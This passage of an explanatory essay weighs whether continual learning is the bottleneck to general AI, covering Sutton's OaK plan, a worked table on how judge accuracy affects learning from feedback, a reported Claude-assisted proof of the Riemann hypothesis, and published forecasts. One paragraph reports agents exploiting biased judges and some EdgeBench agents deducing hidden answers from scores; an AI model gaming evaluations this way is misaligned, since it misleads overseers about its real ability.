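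OaK is still mostly a plan. By Sutton's own estimate, recorded in galtay's notes on one of his talks, some steps seem finished, others would be if continual deep learning worked, at least one has plenty of ideas but no specific proposal, and others have to wait for the rest. So Sutton's alternative to language models has to solve the same problem he criticizes in them. He says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, whose goal is to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

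Developers also froze systems after training long before language models existed. AlphaGo learned by reinforcement, the approach Sutton favours, but its developers had stopped its learning by the time it beat the champion Lee Sedol. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone doesn't solve the problem, and that much of the difficulty is in keeping any deep network learning.

Sutton agrees with Tianqiao Chen that the right structure has to come before scale, but Sutton wants the agent to discover as much of its own structure as possible. According to galtay's notes, only computing resources limit how high the abstractions in OaK can go. If that is true, a larger OaK agent with more experience should become steadily more general. Sutton's objection is therefore specific to scaling language models, and his alternative depends on something very like the claim that scaling model size and experience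 together produces general ability.

Researchers who work on language models expect smaller changes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted in Transformer, expects a major update to the models' algorithms and thinks continual learning is "three or four or five" important papers away. Designs such as Hope may be early steps, but Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just forgets a little less. He wants a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out for itself what problem it is solving, and learn from the results without overwriting what it knew. Nobody has demonstrated all of that in one system, whether a language model or an alternative.

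### Tasks without reliable feedback

An agent can learn from experience only if it gets feedback on whether it did well. Greenblatt says agents lack robust self-verification, the ability to judge their own work correctly even when trying hard to get a favourable verdict. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in a discussion Patel hosted in September 2026. He said each new model removes some weaknesses, but the remaining ones hold it back, including poor judgement and an inability to check itself well enough.

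Simple mistakes in feedback are not fatal. Suppose a judge labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and is right with probability q in both cases. If one method truly succeeds more often than another by a margin d, the judge will report a margin of

(2q − 1) · d

The agent then needs roughly 1 / (2q − 1)² times as many attempts to find out which method is better:

| Accuracy of the judge | Reported share of the true margin | Attempts needed, compared with a perfect judge |
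|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 50% | 4 times |
| 60% | 20% | 25 times |
| 55% | 10% | 100 times |

This helps explain why ReasoningBank worked with a judge that was right only 72.7% of the time. It also shows why slow jobs are difficult. If the coding agent needed a year of Mondays to compare two methods with perfect feedback, it would need four years with a judge that was right three-quarters of the time.

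The calculation assumes the errors are random. If the judge always gives higher scores to confident reports or to code that hides its failures, more attempts only make the agent better at raising its score. Some EdgeBench agents found errors of this kind when they worked out a task's hidden answers from its scores. A stronger agent will find more of them, so scale could make this part of the problem worse unless the judges also improve.

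Patel adds that feedback arrives late. In 2025 he doubted that models would soon learn to do a small company's taxes, because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Mowshowitz replied that such jobs consist of short steps that developers can check separately, such as finding a receipt or filling in a form. Checking each step works well for taxes, but less well for choosing a research direction or designing software that other people will maintain for ten years, because the overall plan can be wrong even when every step looks right.

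Another reply is that people face the same difficulty. Greenblatt says they learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or from the result itself, and nobody gives them an exact score. So reliable external feedback can't be strictly necessary for general ability, and a model whose judgement improved enough could learn in the same way. It is much less clear whether judgement improves with scale as quickly as skill does. In Millidge's scenario for disappointment in 2036, it doesn't, and AI excels at everything developers can turn into a test but never closes the gap between tests and real work.

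### What the Riemann proof settles

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

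A language model contributed a great deal to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. The proof is clearly a new result, so it refutes the common claim that language models have never produced a correct new idea in any field. Critics who stressed data efficiency were still making that claim in late 2025, and they added that a million times more data and computation might not change this.

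Claude's work on the proof also shows how far a model can get without learning in Patel and Sutton's sense. If Claude worked here as deployed models normally do, its weights stayed fixed, and it could keep what it discovered only in its context, its files or the growing proof. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* had already warned that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal. A model may still find something new in an area of mathematics that a mathematician may learn more efficiently.

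The objection about feedback still holds almost entirely. The proof checker Lean gives nearly perfect feedback because it accepts or rejects each step under a fixed set of rules. Byrnes had made this point about an earlier system for mathematics, noting that human mathematicians made progress for centuries without a proof checker. The proof is therefore strong evidence about fields where a computer can check the work, but much weaker evidence about medicine, management or law.

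His linear algebra prediction is harder to assess. In the discussion of his article, Byrnes wrote that language models had not yet produced useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. A proof of this size must define many intermediate objects and reuse them later, which looks like building on new ideas. But Claude already knew much number theory from its training, whereas the model in the thought experiment must learn a whole subject from its context. Mathematicians who study the proof will be able to say whether its central ideas are new or are known ideas in a new combination.

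The proof also does not isolate the effect of size. Claude has improved through better data, more reinforcement learning and better tools as well as scale, and Alpöge's guidance contributed to the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves open whether the work made Claude better at anything else. A reset comparison could test this by giving open problems, first in number theory and then in unrelated fields, to a copy of Claude that kept its record of the project and a copy that did not. For a fair comparison, neither copy should have access to the published proof, since anyone can learn from that. If the copy with the record did better only on problems close to the Riemann hypothesis, the achievement would be extraordinary work within one task, like a very long EdgeBench run, and not evidence that experience produces generality.

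### What each view implies for forecasts

Most published dates concern continual learning and not general AI as such:

| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 |
| Nathan Lambert | In-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Flexible learning on the job | 50% by the end of 2028 |
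| Patel, June 2025 | Learning any office job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |

The forecasters have different standards in mind, so some of these dates are compatible. Lambert could be right about 2027 and Patel about 2032.

If Patel is right that learning on the job is the bottleneck, general AI will arrive later than current models' capabilities suggest, but its effects will then spread fast because all copies of a model can pool what they learn. He doesn't expect a single dramatic release, since companies would ship early, flawed versions. He also argues that the yearly chance of achieving general AI will fall sharply after about 2030, making a long delay more likely than simple extrapolation would imply. Computation for the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, which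 can't continue for long, and progress will then depend mostly on new algorithms.

Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts much of this but reverses the order of events. He expects AI to automate programming first, then AI research, and the automated researchers to solve continual learning soon afterwards. A breakthrough that would otherwise come in 2032 could then arrive in 2028. The Riemann proof makes this order more plausible because it shows that a model can do the most difficult research before it can learn on the job as an employee does. But AI research has no equivalent of Lean for deciding which experiments are worth running. Schulman also points out that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times as productive.

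*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also defends shorter timelines, arguing that methods for updating weights may be closer to working than most people assume. If these methods scale and no other large obstacle appears, general AI could be close. The essay adds that much AI safety research assumes frozen weights and would need rethinking.

The date matters less to Lambert, who already considers today's models a form of general AI and expects assistants to gain better context and memory each year. On that view, forecasters have no missing component to wait for.

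If Byrnes and Sutton are right that general ability requires a different way of learning, forecasts based on current trends are much less informative. Benchmark scores and METR's time horizons can keep rising without showing how close anyone is to inventing that way of learning. This doesn't imply a long wait, since a new method could take decades to find or could appear next year and immediately use all the hardware that companies have built for language models.

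People who think data efficiency is the fundamental problem tend to give the longest timelines, and some have put the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. That confidence was hard to justify even in 2025, and it rested partly on the claim that language models produced no new ideas. If the feedback objection is right, progress would be more uneven, and AI would surpass people in mathematics and much of programming years before it could learn jobs whose results nobody can measure. Any single date forecast for general AI would then depend mostly on which of those jobs the forecaster counts.
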